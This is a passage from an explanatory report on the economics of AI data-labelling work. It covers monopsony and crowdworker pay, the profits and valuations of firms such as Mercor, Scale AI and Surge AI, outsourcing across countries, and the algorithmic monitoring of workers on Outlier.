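In a perfectly competitive labour market, large differences in pay for equivalent work would not last, because a company that paid below the going rate would lose all its workers. A company with monopsony power would keep most of them. Monopsony literally means a single buyer, but each employer can have this power even in a market with many employers. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) explains that the power depends on how strongly the supply of labour to one employer responds to that employer's pay. Economists call this the firm-specific elasticity of labour supply, written here as e. If e is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers.

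The standard model links e to the wage through the marginal revenue product, which is the extra revenue an employer gets from one more unit of labour:

wage = marginal revenue product × e/(1 + e)

With e = 4, the worker gets 4/5, or 80%, of the product. With e = 0.1, the worker gets 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. As e rises towards infinity, the share approaches 100%, which is the competitive result.

The formula follows from the cost of attracting extra workers. Suppose e is 0.1 and a requester buys 1,000 labels at 10 cents each, for $100 in total. To get 1% more labels, the requester must raise the price by 10% and pay the new price for all of them. The 1,010 labels cost $111.10, so the ten additional labels cost the requester $1.11 each, though workers receive only 11 cents for each. Unless a label is worth more than $1.11, the requester makes more profit by staying at 10 cents. That price is about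 9% of the cost of an additional label. If e were 4, a 0.25% rise would attract the ten extra labels, and each would cost about 12.5 cents. The 10-cent price is 80% of that.

Caldwell and colleagues report that most estimates of e for ordinary employers lie between 1 and 4, with a median of around 2. In the simple model, an e of 2 would put wages at two thirds of the marginal revenue product.

In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) used two methods to estimate e on Mechanical Turk, and put it at only about 0.1. Mechanical Turk had looked much more competitive than the markets above, because it had thousands of requesters and a worker could move from one to another in seconds.

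The first estimate used a large collection of tasks copied from the site. Well-paid tasks may be harder and so attract fewer workers, which would distort a simple comparison of tasks by pay. Dube and colleagues used machine learning to predict, from a task's other features, how much it would pay and how fast workers would take it up. Tasks that paid more than predicted found workers only slightly faster than predicted. The second estimate used five earlier experiments in which researchers had randomly varied the pay, so harder tasks could not have systematically paid more. These experiments also gave low values.

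Caldwell and colleagues list three general sources of monopsony power: a small number of employers, differences in what workers want from a job, and the difficulty of finding and comparing jobs. The first is unlikely to explain why workers on Mechanical Turk responded so little to pay, because the platform had so many requesters. The third fits well, because workers saw only some of the available tasks and could not easily work out the hourly pay for any of them. A requester who offered 12 cents instead of 10 would have gained little if few workers noticed the offer or could tell it was better.

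A low e means that requesters were able to underpay, but they did not necessarily all do so. The 9% applies to a requester who seeks maximum profit and worries only about attracting enough workers. Others may think a higher rate is fair, or pay more to encourage careful work. As Caldwell and colleagues note, a minimum wage can also stop an employer from using its power without removing it. Hara and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of requesters paid more than $7.25 for an hour of completed work, though they could probably have found workers for less.

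No one knows how much the typical task was worth to its requester. At $2 an hour, a wage equal to 9% of the product would imply that the worker produced about $22 of value each hour, which is plausible for some labels but doubtful for others. The estimate also comes from a single marketplace that no longer exists. On Outlier or Mercor, a company selects the workers and assigns them to projects, so e may be quite different.

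Critics can use monopsony to argue that data workers earn less than they contribute, without relying on Marx's theory of value. This criticism is narrower than Marx's because the gap between the wage and the marginal product would shrink, and might disappear, if platforms had to compete harder for workers. In Marx's theory, employers take a surplus even in a fully competitive market.

### The argument from free choice

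Platform companies and many economists object to this way of judging pay. They argue that workers can refuse any task they think pays too little, so someone who keeps working for $5.40 an hour must prefer the job to anything else on offer, taking into account more than pay. Remote work saves the time and cost of travelling, and it can fit around a child's naps or a chronic illness. Office jobs have unpaid time too, and an hour's commute for an eight-hour shift reduces $15 an hour to $13.33. On this view, critics are comparing crowdwork with standard jobs that many of these workers cannot get or do not want, and rules that made crowdwork more expensive might leave them without work.

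Outlier describes its work as a "flexible, low-commitment option for earning additional income". Mercor likewise said that its contractors "choose when and how much to work". It made this statement to the magazine that published *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by a television writer who had turned to AI training.

There is good evidence that workers value remote work. Even in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, many respondents wanted to stay in their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. A third reported a disability. One contractor on Google projects had moved to online work to avoid another COVID infection after catching it three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania who could not afford childcare worked while her daughter played or slept. For people like them, remote work has a value that the effective wage does not measure. Oxford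 Economics' survey of Outlier workers also suggests that workers value remote work.

Workers who are free to refuse tasks still can't always work when they want to, so this flexibility is worth most to people who don't depend on the income. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 85% said their employer expected them to remain on call when there were no tasks. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk, recalled people leaving their computers on and starting work at three in the morning because good tasks might appear at any time. A Portuguese worker for Outlier sometimes received an email at about one in the morning announcing new tasks, which were all gone by breakfast. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers in various online jobs, describes the same problem as an autonomy paradox, in which people take up platform work for the free time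 and then spend that time on unpaid tasks such as writing proposals.

A data worker who needs the money for rent may have to take a bad task that someone with a salary elsewhere could easily turn down. UCLA Anderson Review, summarising a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, reports that about 60% used the site to supplement other work. Only one in five called the platform unfair, which supports the companies' argument, but workers' satisfaction was strongly associated with how long they spent looking for work. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 45% of respondents had no other job, and a quarter received public assistance. Neither survey represents all data workers, but together they suggest that a large minority depend on this income.

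The companies' argument also confuses whether a job is worth taking with whether it pays competitively. When someone freely accepts a job, it is probably better than the alternatives they know about, but it may still pay less than a competitive market would. Caldwell and colleagues list differences in what workers want from a job as one source of monopsony power, and a need for flexible remote work is a clear example. Someone who can only work from home is less likely to leave when the pay falls, so the employer can pay that person less. The worker can value the job and still be underpaid. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher in Berlin who has studied data workers, told AlgorithmWatch that for some people such contract work is "the best of bad alternatives".

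Defenders of the platforms are right that a badly designed pay rule could eliminate work and leave some workers worse off. But the monopsony model weakens the usual assumption that higher pay must mean fewer jobs. In this model, an employer with the power to set wages limits hiring even when extra workers would produce enough to justify their pay, because attracting them would mean raising everyone's pay. A moderate wage floor removes this reason to limit hiring, since the employer has to pay everyone the higher rate anyway. A floor above what the work is worth would still reduce the number of tasks.

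### Well-paid experts

The companies' case is strongest for specialists. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's website gave an average rate of $86 an hour. Bianet mentions rates of $150 and more, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) says that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour. These wages are not low even after counting unpaid time, since someone on $86 an hour who went unpaid for a third of the time would still make about $57 an hour. AI companies need people with rare qualifications and have less power to underpay them, because these people usually have other ways to earn a living.

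But a high hourly rate does not guarantee a good income. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. If the average rate was still $86, the average contractor had roughly an hour and a half of paid work a day. Many have other jobs and may not want more work. Fortune reports that some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. These figures do not show how many would have worked longer if Mercor had offered them the hours.

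Contractors' accounts suggest that some would have. The television writer in *I Work in Hollywood* saw a project close within a couple of hours. A team leader had warned the writer not to rely on the work, and called it a "second job". *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, June 2026) describes high pay at Uber's AI-training business alongside chaotic scheduling and dismissals that confused contractors. Such workers have little reason to complain about the hourly rate, but the company decides how many hours they get and can cut them to zero without notice.

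## Who profits along the supply chain and why the work moves

A worker's hourly rate doesn't show what the client paid for the same hour. The difference goes to the companies in between, and most of them keep the amount secret.

### Where a client's dollar goes

Mercor, a large data company, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to financial documents reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

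Suppose an AI lab pays Mercor $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so it kept 33 cents of each dollar after the direct costs of the work. If contractors' pay made up nearly all of those costs, the lawyer would get about $67. Mercor pays its own staff and computing bills out of its $33, so not all of it is profit. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. If the lawyer works one unpaid hour for every three paid ones, the $67 falls to about $50 for each hour at the computer.

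Mercor sells specialists' time, so its figures are a poor guide to cheaper work that passes through several firms. The share each firm keeps is rarely public. In a hypothetical case where a platform kept a third of a $10 payment and a local subcontractor kept a third of the rest, the worker would get $4.44. The names of the firms can also be secret. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO.

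The AI developer's gain is even harder to measure. According to GIZ, developers gain by paying the lower wages of poorer countries and by turning the data into an asset they own. Someone with access to the contracts could calculate the saving on wages. But a model also depends on chips, engineers and huge amounts of text, so nobody can say how much of a chatbot's revenue its data workers produced.

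### Margin, rent and company value

Critics often treat all the money companies make from data work as profit on labour. Mercor's $33 mostly fits that description, since it is the difference between what Mercor charges for an hour of work and what it pays the contractor. If Mercor raised contractors' pay by 10% without raising its prices, the lawyer would get about $74 and the margin would fall to 26%. That is close to the 27% Mercor made in 2025, so it could probably afford a modest rise. The AI labs would have to fund a much larger one.

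In economics, rent is income from controlling access to something other people need. Amazon's fee on Mechanical Turk was largely rent, because Amazon collected it whenever a requester paid a worker but did not set the price of the task. A marketplace that takes a percentage earns more when pay rises, as long as requesters keep buying, so its workers have less reason to fight it over wages than over its fee and rules.

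Large technology companies could also charge rent to data companies. According to Silva, Amazon and Microsoft recommend labelling suppliers in their cloud marketplaces, and Google has built the services of one supplier, Labelbox, into its AI platform. This gives the three companies some control over which suppliers reach their customers, although Silva has no figures for what they charge. Part of Mercor's margin may also be rent. An AI lab could recruit its own lawyers, but Foody says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. If rivals built equally good networks, Mercor could still charge for vetting and organising people, but no longer charge extra for access to them.

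Owners can also gain when the company becomes more valuable. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which valued the company at about $29 billion, roughly twice its value a year earlier. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale on the deal, said that Scale would distribute the money to shareholders and others with vested equity. The Information reported that they also kept their existing holdings. TechCrunch's *New details emerge on Meta’s $14.3B deal for Scale* (2025) put the payout to one early investor, Accel, at $2.5 billion. That equals all the revenue Scale has collected since its founding in 2016, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

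Scale's owners therefore received nearly six times as much as its clients had ever paid it. Margins on past labelling cannot explain that sum. Meta was paying for what it expected from Scale in future and for people, since Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory and took about ten employees with him. Meta did not get formal control. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes.

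Mercor's owners have gained in a similar way. In November 2026 investors put $750 million into a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion and let employees sell some of their shares. Forbes estimates that each of the three founders holds about 21%, worth $4.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion*, 2026). Hourly contractors gain nothing from a higher valuation unless they own shares.

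### Profit or growth

Scale made its owners rich without making a profit, at least in 2024. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of technology news, contrasts Scale with Surge AI, which had higher revenue, about 110 employees and no outside investors, and had been profitable from the start. Surge publishes no accounts, so its figures are less certain than the others. The estimate of its 2025 revenue comes from *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026).

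| Company | Revenue | Profit | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024; just under $1 billion in 2025 | None in 2024 | $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion in 2024; $1.4 billion in 2025 | Reportedly profitable since 2020 | Up to $30 billion, discussed in 2025 |
| Mercor | About $360 million in 2025; $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Unknown after overheads; gross margin of 33% in spring 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |

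Investors in a loss-making company can still gain if someone later pays more for their shares, and fast-growing revenue helps attract buyers. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion at the end of October 2026, about four times the rate ten months earlier. Valuations can also far exceed sales. Osawa, in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, describes a Chinese company valued at $1 billion on $30 million in orders.

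A company that puts growth first may pay more and accept a thin margin to attract the people its clients want, as Mercor seems to have done in 2025. But investors expect profits eventually. Mercor's documents forecast a gross margin of 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay remained the main direct cost, their share of each dollar of revenue would fall to about 44 cents by 2030. Hourly pay would not have to fall, because Mercor plans to sell more products that need less human time, such as simulated software in which AI systems practise tasks.

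Surge is a good test of whether investors are to blame. Its founder owns about 75% of it and it grew without outside money, so venture capitalists cannot have been demanding growth. Yet *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an investigation by Rojas for the news agency AFP, reports that Surge has also faced legal action in the United States. One lawsuit does not establish that conditions at Surge and Scale are alike, but it does show that a company can get into disputes without venture investors.

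Scale, Surge and Mercor all need to win and keep orders from a small number of AI developers. This dependence probably affects workers more directly than who owns the data company does. The pressure on Scale goes beyond making an annual profit, and investors' demand for growth does not explain the pressure on Surge.

### How contracts pass risk down

Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 suppliers of data work between them. Amazon appears to use 18. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue, so the client can switch suppliers much more easily than the supplier can replace the client.

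In 2024, Google ended a contract that provided about 30% of the revenue of Appen, an outsourcing firm. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency. The timing does not prove that the raise caused Google to leave, but a client looking for efficiency would be unlikely to ignore a 45% increase in pay. Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 employees. The number of contractors who lost work is not public.

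Clients also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with labour. Google was Scale's largest client and spent $150 million with it in 2024, according to Verdict. It planned to spend $200 million in 2025, but prepared to leave once Meta, a competitor, owned almost half of Scale. A month after the Meta deal, Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told Silva that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. Its revenue still grew that year, as it moved towards building AI applications for companies and governments. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale cut dozens more jobs in December 2026, this time in the team that serves AI labs. Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina,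 2026).

A data company can survive such losses because its contracts let it stop paying workers almost immediately, as Mercor did when it cancelled Katya's project. GIZ reports that many workers in Africa and Asia have very short contracts or no written terms, and that layers of subcontracting leave them outside national labour law.

Secrecy makes losses harder to recover. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms, told Rojas that one of them had failed to pay about $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software. A non-disclosure agreement barred Fuentes from naming the company. Such agreements may protect a client's product plans, but this one also stopped Fuentes from warning others about the company.

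Silva cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that the terms of a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. A worker owed $30 then has to sue alone, which will almost always cost more than the worker could recover. A company that owes $30 to each of 10,000 workers could therefore keep $300,000. Silva drew examples from public sources and did not review contracts systematically, so the study does not establish how common such waivers are.

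Platforms can also shut out a whole group of workers. Data labellers in Kenya say that Remotasks, a Scale subsidiary, cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale told Rojas that it had closed accounts that broke its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. The client at the top of the chain can usually say that it is not the employer. When GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for their employment conditions.

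Clients can set conditions for their suppliers if they choose. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, though this may not cover unpaid time. Amazon has labour standards for its suppliers. However, Silva found that Amazon's descriptions of how it screens labelling companies for its marketplace mention cybersecurity and confidentiality but no check on working conditions.

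### Why the work goes where it does

Cheap labour attracts data work, but is useful to clients only if workers have the right language, education and internet connection. Casilli and colleagues examined how these factors combine in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. Their French research programme, DiPLab, collected nearly 2,000 questionnaires and about 270 interviews in the four countries between 2018 and 2023.

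In Venezuela, an economic crisis left many educated people with computers but without a decent wage. International platforms paid in dollars, which made even badly paid tasks attractive as the local currency lost value. Madagascar is poor too, but many people there lack an internet connection good enough to work from home, so French technology companies hire small local firms that provide the equipment. For these companies, workers who speak French matter more than the lowest possible wage.

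Some data work stays in rich countries. About 260,000 people in France did tasks that required knowledge of the language or culture. Most of the workers DiPLab surveyed there were women, many with children, and more than one in five lived below the poverty line. In Brazil, 40% of respondents were unemployed, had no professional activity or worked informally. Casilli and colleagues conclude that AI producers find affordable workers wherever people are at a disadvantage, whether the disadvantage affects most of a country or only one group within it.

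The study is better at explaining why particular people take data work than at measuring how much of it each country does. Its questionnaires reached platform workers through only three platforms, and the Malagasy respondents were employees of local firms. Some of the differences between countries may therefore be differences between types of employer.

Location also affects how companies treat people who do the same job. Silva reports that Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, found substantially worse conditions for crowdworkers in the Global South than for those in the North, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better. Higher productivity in rich countries cannot explain that gap. The obvious explanation is that people with worse alternatives will accept worse terms.

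Old colonial ties explain some of the routes data work takes, such as those from French-speaking Africa to France and from the Philippines to the United States. But although Spain and Portugal colonised most of Latin America, data workers there now depend mainly on North American clients. Some African work also goes to China through the Gulf. Casilli and colleagues regard colonial history and newer political and commercial ties as equally important.

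### What extractivism adds to exploitation

Posada (2026) examines Venezuela more closely in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an extract from the book *Platform Extractivism*. Posada interviewed 38 data workers, studied web traffic and analysed the instructions that platforms give annotators.

One chapter opens with María and Rogelio, who lost their jobs in Colombia because of the pandemic and returned to Venezuela with their two children. A friend told the family about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks. Their 13-year-old son opened a Hive account and labelled street scenes on one of the computers the government had given schoolchildren years before. He eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio, a computer science teacher, joined in and made just over $2 on his first day. Soon all four were working, and they learned how to do the tasks from YouTube videos. The children outlined objects on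 roads, and their parents labelled supermarket and warehouse goods.

In December 2020 the family found a better-paid task called "Beast Mode", which involved labelling objects in flats, and together they earned $20 on their best day. Early in 2021 pay fell sharply, Beast Mode disappeared from Hive, and Remotasks ended its hourly pay. By the summer the family could not reach the $5 a week that Hive required for a payout. They told Posada that they were grateful for what they had earned but could not go on.

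Exploitation in Marx's sense, where an employer keeps the surplus value workers produce, can happen to a labeller in Ohio or Caracas. Extractivism is a term from Latin American debates about economies that export oil, minerals or crops while most of the processing and profit-making happen abroad. Posada uses the term to connect data work with the region's longer history of exploited labour, appropriated resources and colonial power.

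The comparison draws attention to things that a calculation of wages, margins or surplus value per hour mostly leaves out. The Venezuelan state and the family, not Hive, had paid for Rogelio's education and the boy's computer, and an economic crisis made both available to foreign companies at a very low price. The platforms also left little behind. When the rates fell, the family had no severance pay and no local employer to complain to.

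But labelling a picture does not use up a worker's skill the way drilling uses up an oil field, and workers can refuse tasks or teach one another to do them better. A theory that compares workers to a resource can make them look passive, as Braverman's critics said his did. The family, however, made its own decisions, from the boy's first account to the division of tasks.

The term "extraction" can also hide who gains. It may refer to a platform's margin, a marketplace's fee or a rise in Scale's share price, and these call for different remedies. Higher pay reduces a margin, but workers gain from a rise in the company's value only if they own part of it. The term works best when money and data move between unequal countries. It fits less well for a mother in France who labels data for a French company, or an unemployed writer in California, although both may need the work just as badly.

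### Whether the jobs help poor workers

Like the World Bank, many development economists and outsourcing companies compare data work with other local jobs. They add that if criticism drives clients away, workers may lose the best job they can get.

Casilli and colleagues are critics, but their findings provide some support for this view. Most of the employees they studied in Madagascar had better wages and social protection than informal workers, and many saw data work as their first step into formal employment. For Venezuelans, platform earnings were higher and more stable than local wages. These are substantial benefits in countries where most people are poor.

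The gains for workers are also limited. About half of a Malagasy worker's pay was a performance bonus, so income varied from month to month. Workers said their pay was low for the cost of living in the capital, particularly if they had children. They could move to other jobs at the same level, for example from annotation to content moderation, but French clients kept such close control that few management jobs were left for local people. Most regarded the work as temporary and hoped for something closer to their training, though the economy offered few such jobs. In Venezuela, María and Rogelio's best earnings did not last into the spring.

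Some outsourcing firms go further and aim to hire people from poor backgrounds, a practice known as impact sourcing. Supporters say it raises workers' incomes during the job and gives them experience that helps them find the next one. The results from Madagascar cannot show whether this is true, because three quarters of the workers studied had degrees and might have earned more than the average informal worker anyway. A fair test would offer jobs by lottery to some qualified applicants and compare their incomes several years later with those of the applicants who were not offered one. It would also have to include people whose contracts had ended, whom firms leave out when they report only current employees' pay.

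The development argument creates a problem for anyone who wants to raise pay. If Kenya alone imposes a higher minimum, a client can send the work to another country. A minimum that applies wherever a client sends its work, like Anthropic's $16 an hour, prevents this. But if that rate applied everywhere, much of the financial reason to hire in Kenya or Madagascar would disappear, and some of the jobs might go to richer countries. A minimum tied to local living costs would protect more of those jobs, but it would also let clients keep paying a Kenyan much less than an American for the same label.

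## What platforms record about workers and how they use it

An AI lab that pays $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time wants assurance that a lawyer spent an hour on its project. The data company has no office where it can watch the lawyer work, so it relies on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, rate, pay or remove workers. The practice is common outside data work too. A 2024 survey found that it influenced the work of 42.3% of workers in the European Union, according to a report on workers' data rights from FES, a German political foundation.

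Outlier is a good case for testing the critics' claim that platforms use such software to control workers, because its owner, Scale AI, publishes some of its rules on monitoring and European researchers have examined what the site does in a worker's browser.

### Identity checks and time limits

New contributors to Outlier must prove who they are. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company and its verification contractor, Persona, to collect selfies, video or audio recordings and pictures of an identity document, and to use them to measure the worker's face. They may do this at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Scale can keep the results for up to two years after the worker last uses the service.

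The face check determines who can open an account and keep using it. Nag (2026) reports in a Norwegian newspaper article, *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* ("AI company collects workers' personal data"), that European data workers often had to hand over biometric data, which are bodily measurements that can identify a person. Workers may not learn what prompted a request for a selfie. Scale says there is an alternative to the face check "under certain circumstances" but does not list them.

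Once work starts, software times each task. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and watched"), a 2026 article in the Italian magazine IrpiMedia, reports that Outlier workers told researchers they usually had about 20 minutes per task and got half the pay if they took longer. If a task with a 20-minute limit pays $10, a worker who finishes in 19 minutes earns $31.58 an hour, while one who takes 21 minutes gets $5, or $14.29 an hour. A worker who notices a possible mistake in the nineteenth minute therefore has a strong reason to submit the answer anyway.

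Timing records can also affect workers who never exceed a time limit. UNI Europa, the European federation of service unions, warns in *New report*, a case study of workplace software, that companies can combine many workers' records to standardise and speed up a job. A platform that knew how long 1,000 people took to complete a task could shorten the limit for all of them. Each worker would see the new limit but not the data used to set it.

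### Check tasks and bad luck

Platforms measure workers' accuracy by mixing in check tasks, which have known answers, without announcing them. The platform removes people who score below a set level, as Figure Eight did. Workers cannot tell which tasks are checks, and they may find out that they failed only when the work stops.

A short test makes many mistakes even when its answer key is perfect. Suppose a worker is right 90% of the time and must get at least 8 of 10 check tasks right. If a mistake on one task does not make a mistake on another more likely, the probability of getting exactly k right is

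P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of ten. The worker has a 34.9% chance of getting all ten right, a 38.7% chance of nine and a 19.4% chance of eight. These add up to 93%, so this good worker still fails about 7% of the time. If the platform repeats the test ten times, the chance of failing at least once rises to 52%.

The same test lets careless people through. Someone who is right only 70% of the time passes 38% of the time. A longer test with the same pass mark of 80% separates the two workers much better:

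| Worker's true accuracy | Chance of failing with 10 check tasks | Chance of failing with 40 check tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 62% | 89% |

A platform that pays for check tasks spends money on answers it already has, so it has a reason to keep tests short.

Errors in the answer key make accurate workers fail more often. Suppose each task is a choice between two answers and the key is wrong for one task in 20. A worker who is right 90% of the time now agrees with the key only 86% of the time and fails the ten-task test 15.5% of the time, more than twice as often as with a correct key. There is much more room to dispute the key when workers judge which of two chatbot answers is more helpful than when they draw a box around a pedestrian.

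Platforms could show workers the tasks they got wrong and let them appeal. But workers could then pass the answers on to others, and platforms would have to write new check tasks. That would take real work, though a platform could reduce it by retiring a check task once someone has appealed against it.

### Keystrokes, replays and screenshots

Check tasks test a worker's answers but not how the worker arrived at them. A website can also record the process by logging clicks, cursor movements and keystrokes. Session replay software turns such logs into something like a video of the visit. It typically saves the page's layout at the start, then records each change and when it happened, so that someone can later see what was on the screen at any moment. Online shops use it to find out where customers get stuck, and can usually choose to hide what people type.

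Fullstory sells session-replay software. In a complaint to the French privacy regulator, the privacy group noyb alleges that Fullstory's code logged cursor activity and keyboard input on Outlier and contacted other computers every few seconds, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Researchers found that the file could produce a video of an entire work session. Workers would not see this recording, though they might see a cookie notice. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, describes the researchers' finding but does not mention anyone at Scale watching such a video, so it is unclear which decisions, if any, the replays inform.

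Scale has a separate tool that takes screenshots on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the company's notice about the tool, dated 19 August 2026. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. It can capture other tabs, private messages and information about people unconnected to Outlier. Scale says that it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days and video after 90, with some exceptions, and that the tool does not use the webcam or microphone.

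Workers switch this tool on themselves, so they know when it is running, but they know less about what will count against them. According to the notice, automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single picture can be enough. One picture a minute comes to 480 in an eight-hour day. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, an honest worker would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that day and a 62% chance over 20 days. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they would probably cluster, because someone who keeps the same unusual program open all day would trigger the same error repeatedly.

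### Scores, task offers and removal

Platforms reduce these records to scores, and the same number of rejections can lower one worker's score much more than another's. On Mechanical Turk, a newcomer with two rejections in the first 20 tasks had a rating of 90% and needed another 20 approvals in a row to reach the usual cut-off of 95%. Two rejections would have lowered the rating of someone with 10,000 tasks and no earlier rejections to 99.98%. Mechanical Turk workers could at least work out how a rejection had changed their rating.

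Outlier's system for suggesting tasks is harder to follow. Scale AI says that it may use registration details, a worker's activity and automatically collected information to suggest tasks, so that workers get a relevant experience and clients get the most qualified people. Workers can see the tasks they are offered, but not which records led to those offers or what the software would have offered if they had done better that week.

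Scores and task offers influence when people work, even without a fixed schedule. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who spent two years studying Outlier, told Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." Bot Mutiny reports that workers told Le Bonniec about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows 7.2 minutes per task without sleep. Those tasks must have been much shorter than the 20-minute tasks, or almost nobody could have earned the bonus.

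At the end of this sequence, the platform can cut a worker's pay or close their account. When Outlier suspended the Indian worker's account, the worker lost pay at the same time. The sequence includes all three parts of control that Edwards describes, but a worker who wants to contest a decision may find no foreman who made it.

Ordinary employers are moving in a similar direction. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a research project on European workplaces, describes companies that began by recording performance and increasingly use the records to direct tasks and make automated decisions. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) draws on Reddit posts and interviews with workers in a range of sectors. Workers complained that they knew little about the systems and had little say in their use. Some shared grievances with other workers in the same position or found technical ways to get round the software.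 Such a trick is riskier for a data worker if the platform mistakes it for fraud.

### Surveillance at Scale

The most detailed study of monitoring in data work is *Surveillance at Scale*, published on 15 October 2026 by DiPLab and Reversing.Works. DiPLab also ran the four-country survey of data workers. Reversing.Works is a collective that reverse-engineers workplace software to help unions. The two groups interviewed 35 European workers and analysed Outlier's trackers, which are pieces of code that send another company information about a visit to the site.

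Hetzscholdt (2026) used ChatGPT to summarise the study and the complaints that followed. According to that summary, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, the technical sample consisted of 11 workers' browser records, and the researchers also read 94 instruction manuals. These details are less certain than the number of interviews, which comes from a journalist's account.

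Most of the people interviewed had degrees and lived in expensive countries. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, which IrpiMedia describes as 30% less than the cost of living. Recruitment advertisements had promised up to $30 or $40 an hour, but we can't tell how far actual pay fell short of that without knowing how many hours they worked.

Pay depended partly on speed. Outlier released tasks in batches that several workers could see at once, and whoever clicked on a task first got it. When a batch ran out, workers did not know when the next would come, and Outlier did not pay them for waiting. One worker, identified by the pseudonym Clara, started working for Outlier while she was studying, unemployed and moving house. She told the magazine that she finished each task as fast as she could and immediately began another because other workers would otherwise take it.

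The researchers also concluded that an automated system assigned tasks using data about workers' performance and behaviour. This is compatible with the race to click, since software can decide who sees a batch before workers compete for it. Scale AI says it uses activity data to suggest tasks. But interviews and browser records cannot show how much weight the system gives to speed, accuracy or anything else, because the calculation happens on the company's computers.

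The evidence on trackers is more direct. A browser can save a log of every request a page makes, including the address contacted, the time and often the information sent. If the log shows a request to LinkedIn while a worker was doing a task, LinkedIn very probably received it. The log does not show what LinkedIn did with the information, and it may not show whether the worker had clicked "accept" on an earlier visit.

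The study identified 16 tracking programs, which together recorded biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform. IrpiMedia adds that information went to AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, but this finding needs more support. According to Hetzscholdt, Persona names these companies as subcontractors for extracting and analysing data but notes that it does not use all of them for every service. The list therefore shows only where workers' data could go, and an investigator would need Persona's records to prove that a particular selfie was sent to any of these companies.

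The researchers had a legal aim from the start. *AI Workers' rights litigation*, an outline Le Bonniec and Casilli wrote before the study came out, describes a project that would begin with interviews, continue with technical tests and end in lawsuits or complaints. The French legal group Intérêt à Agir was a partner, and the European AI & Society Fund gave a grant. The researchers therefore had a reason to look for violations, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk to them. The interviews do not show how common a problem is among more than 900,000 registered workers. Bias is less of a concern with the browser logs, because any engineer with access to a worker's account could repeat the test.

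### The privacy complaints and Scale's reply

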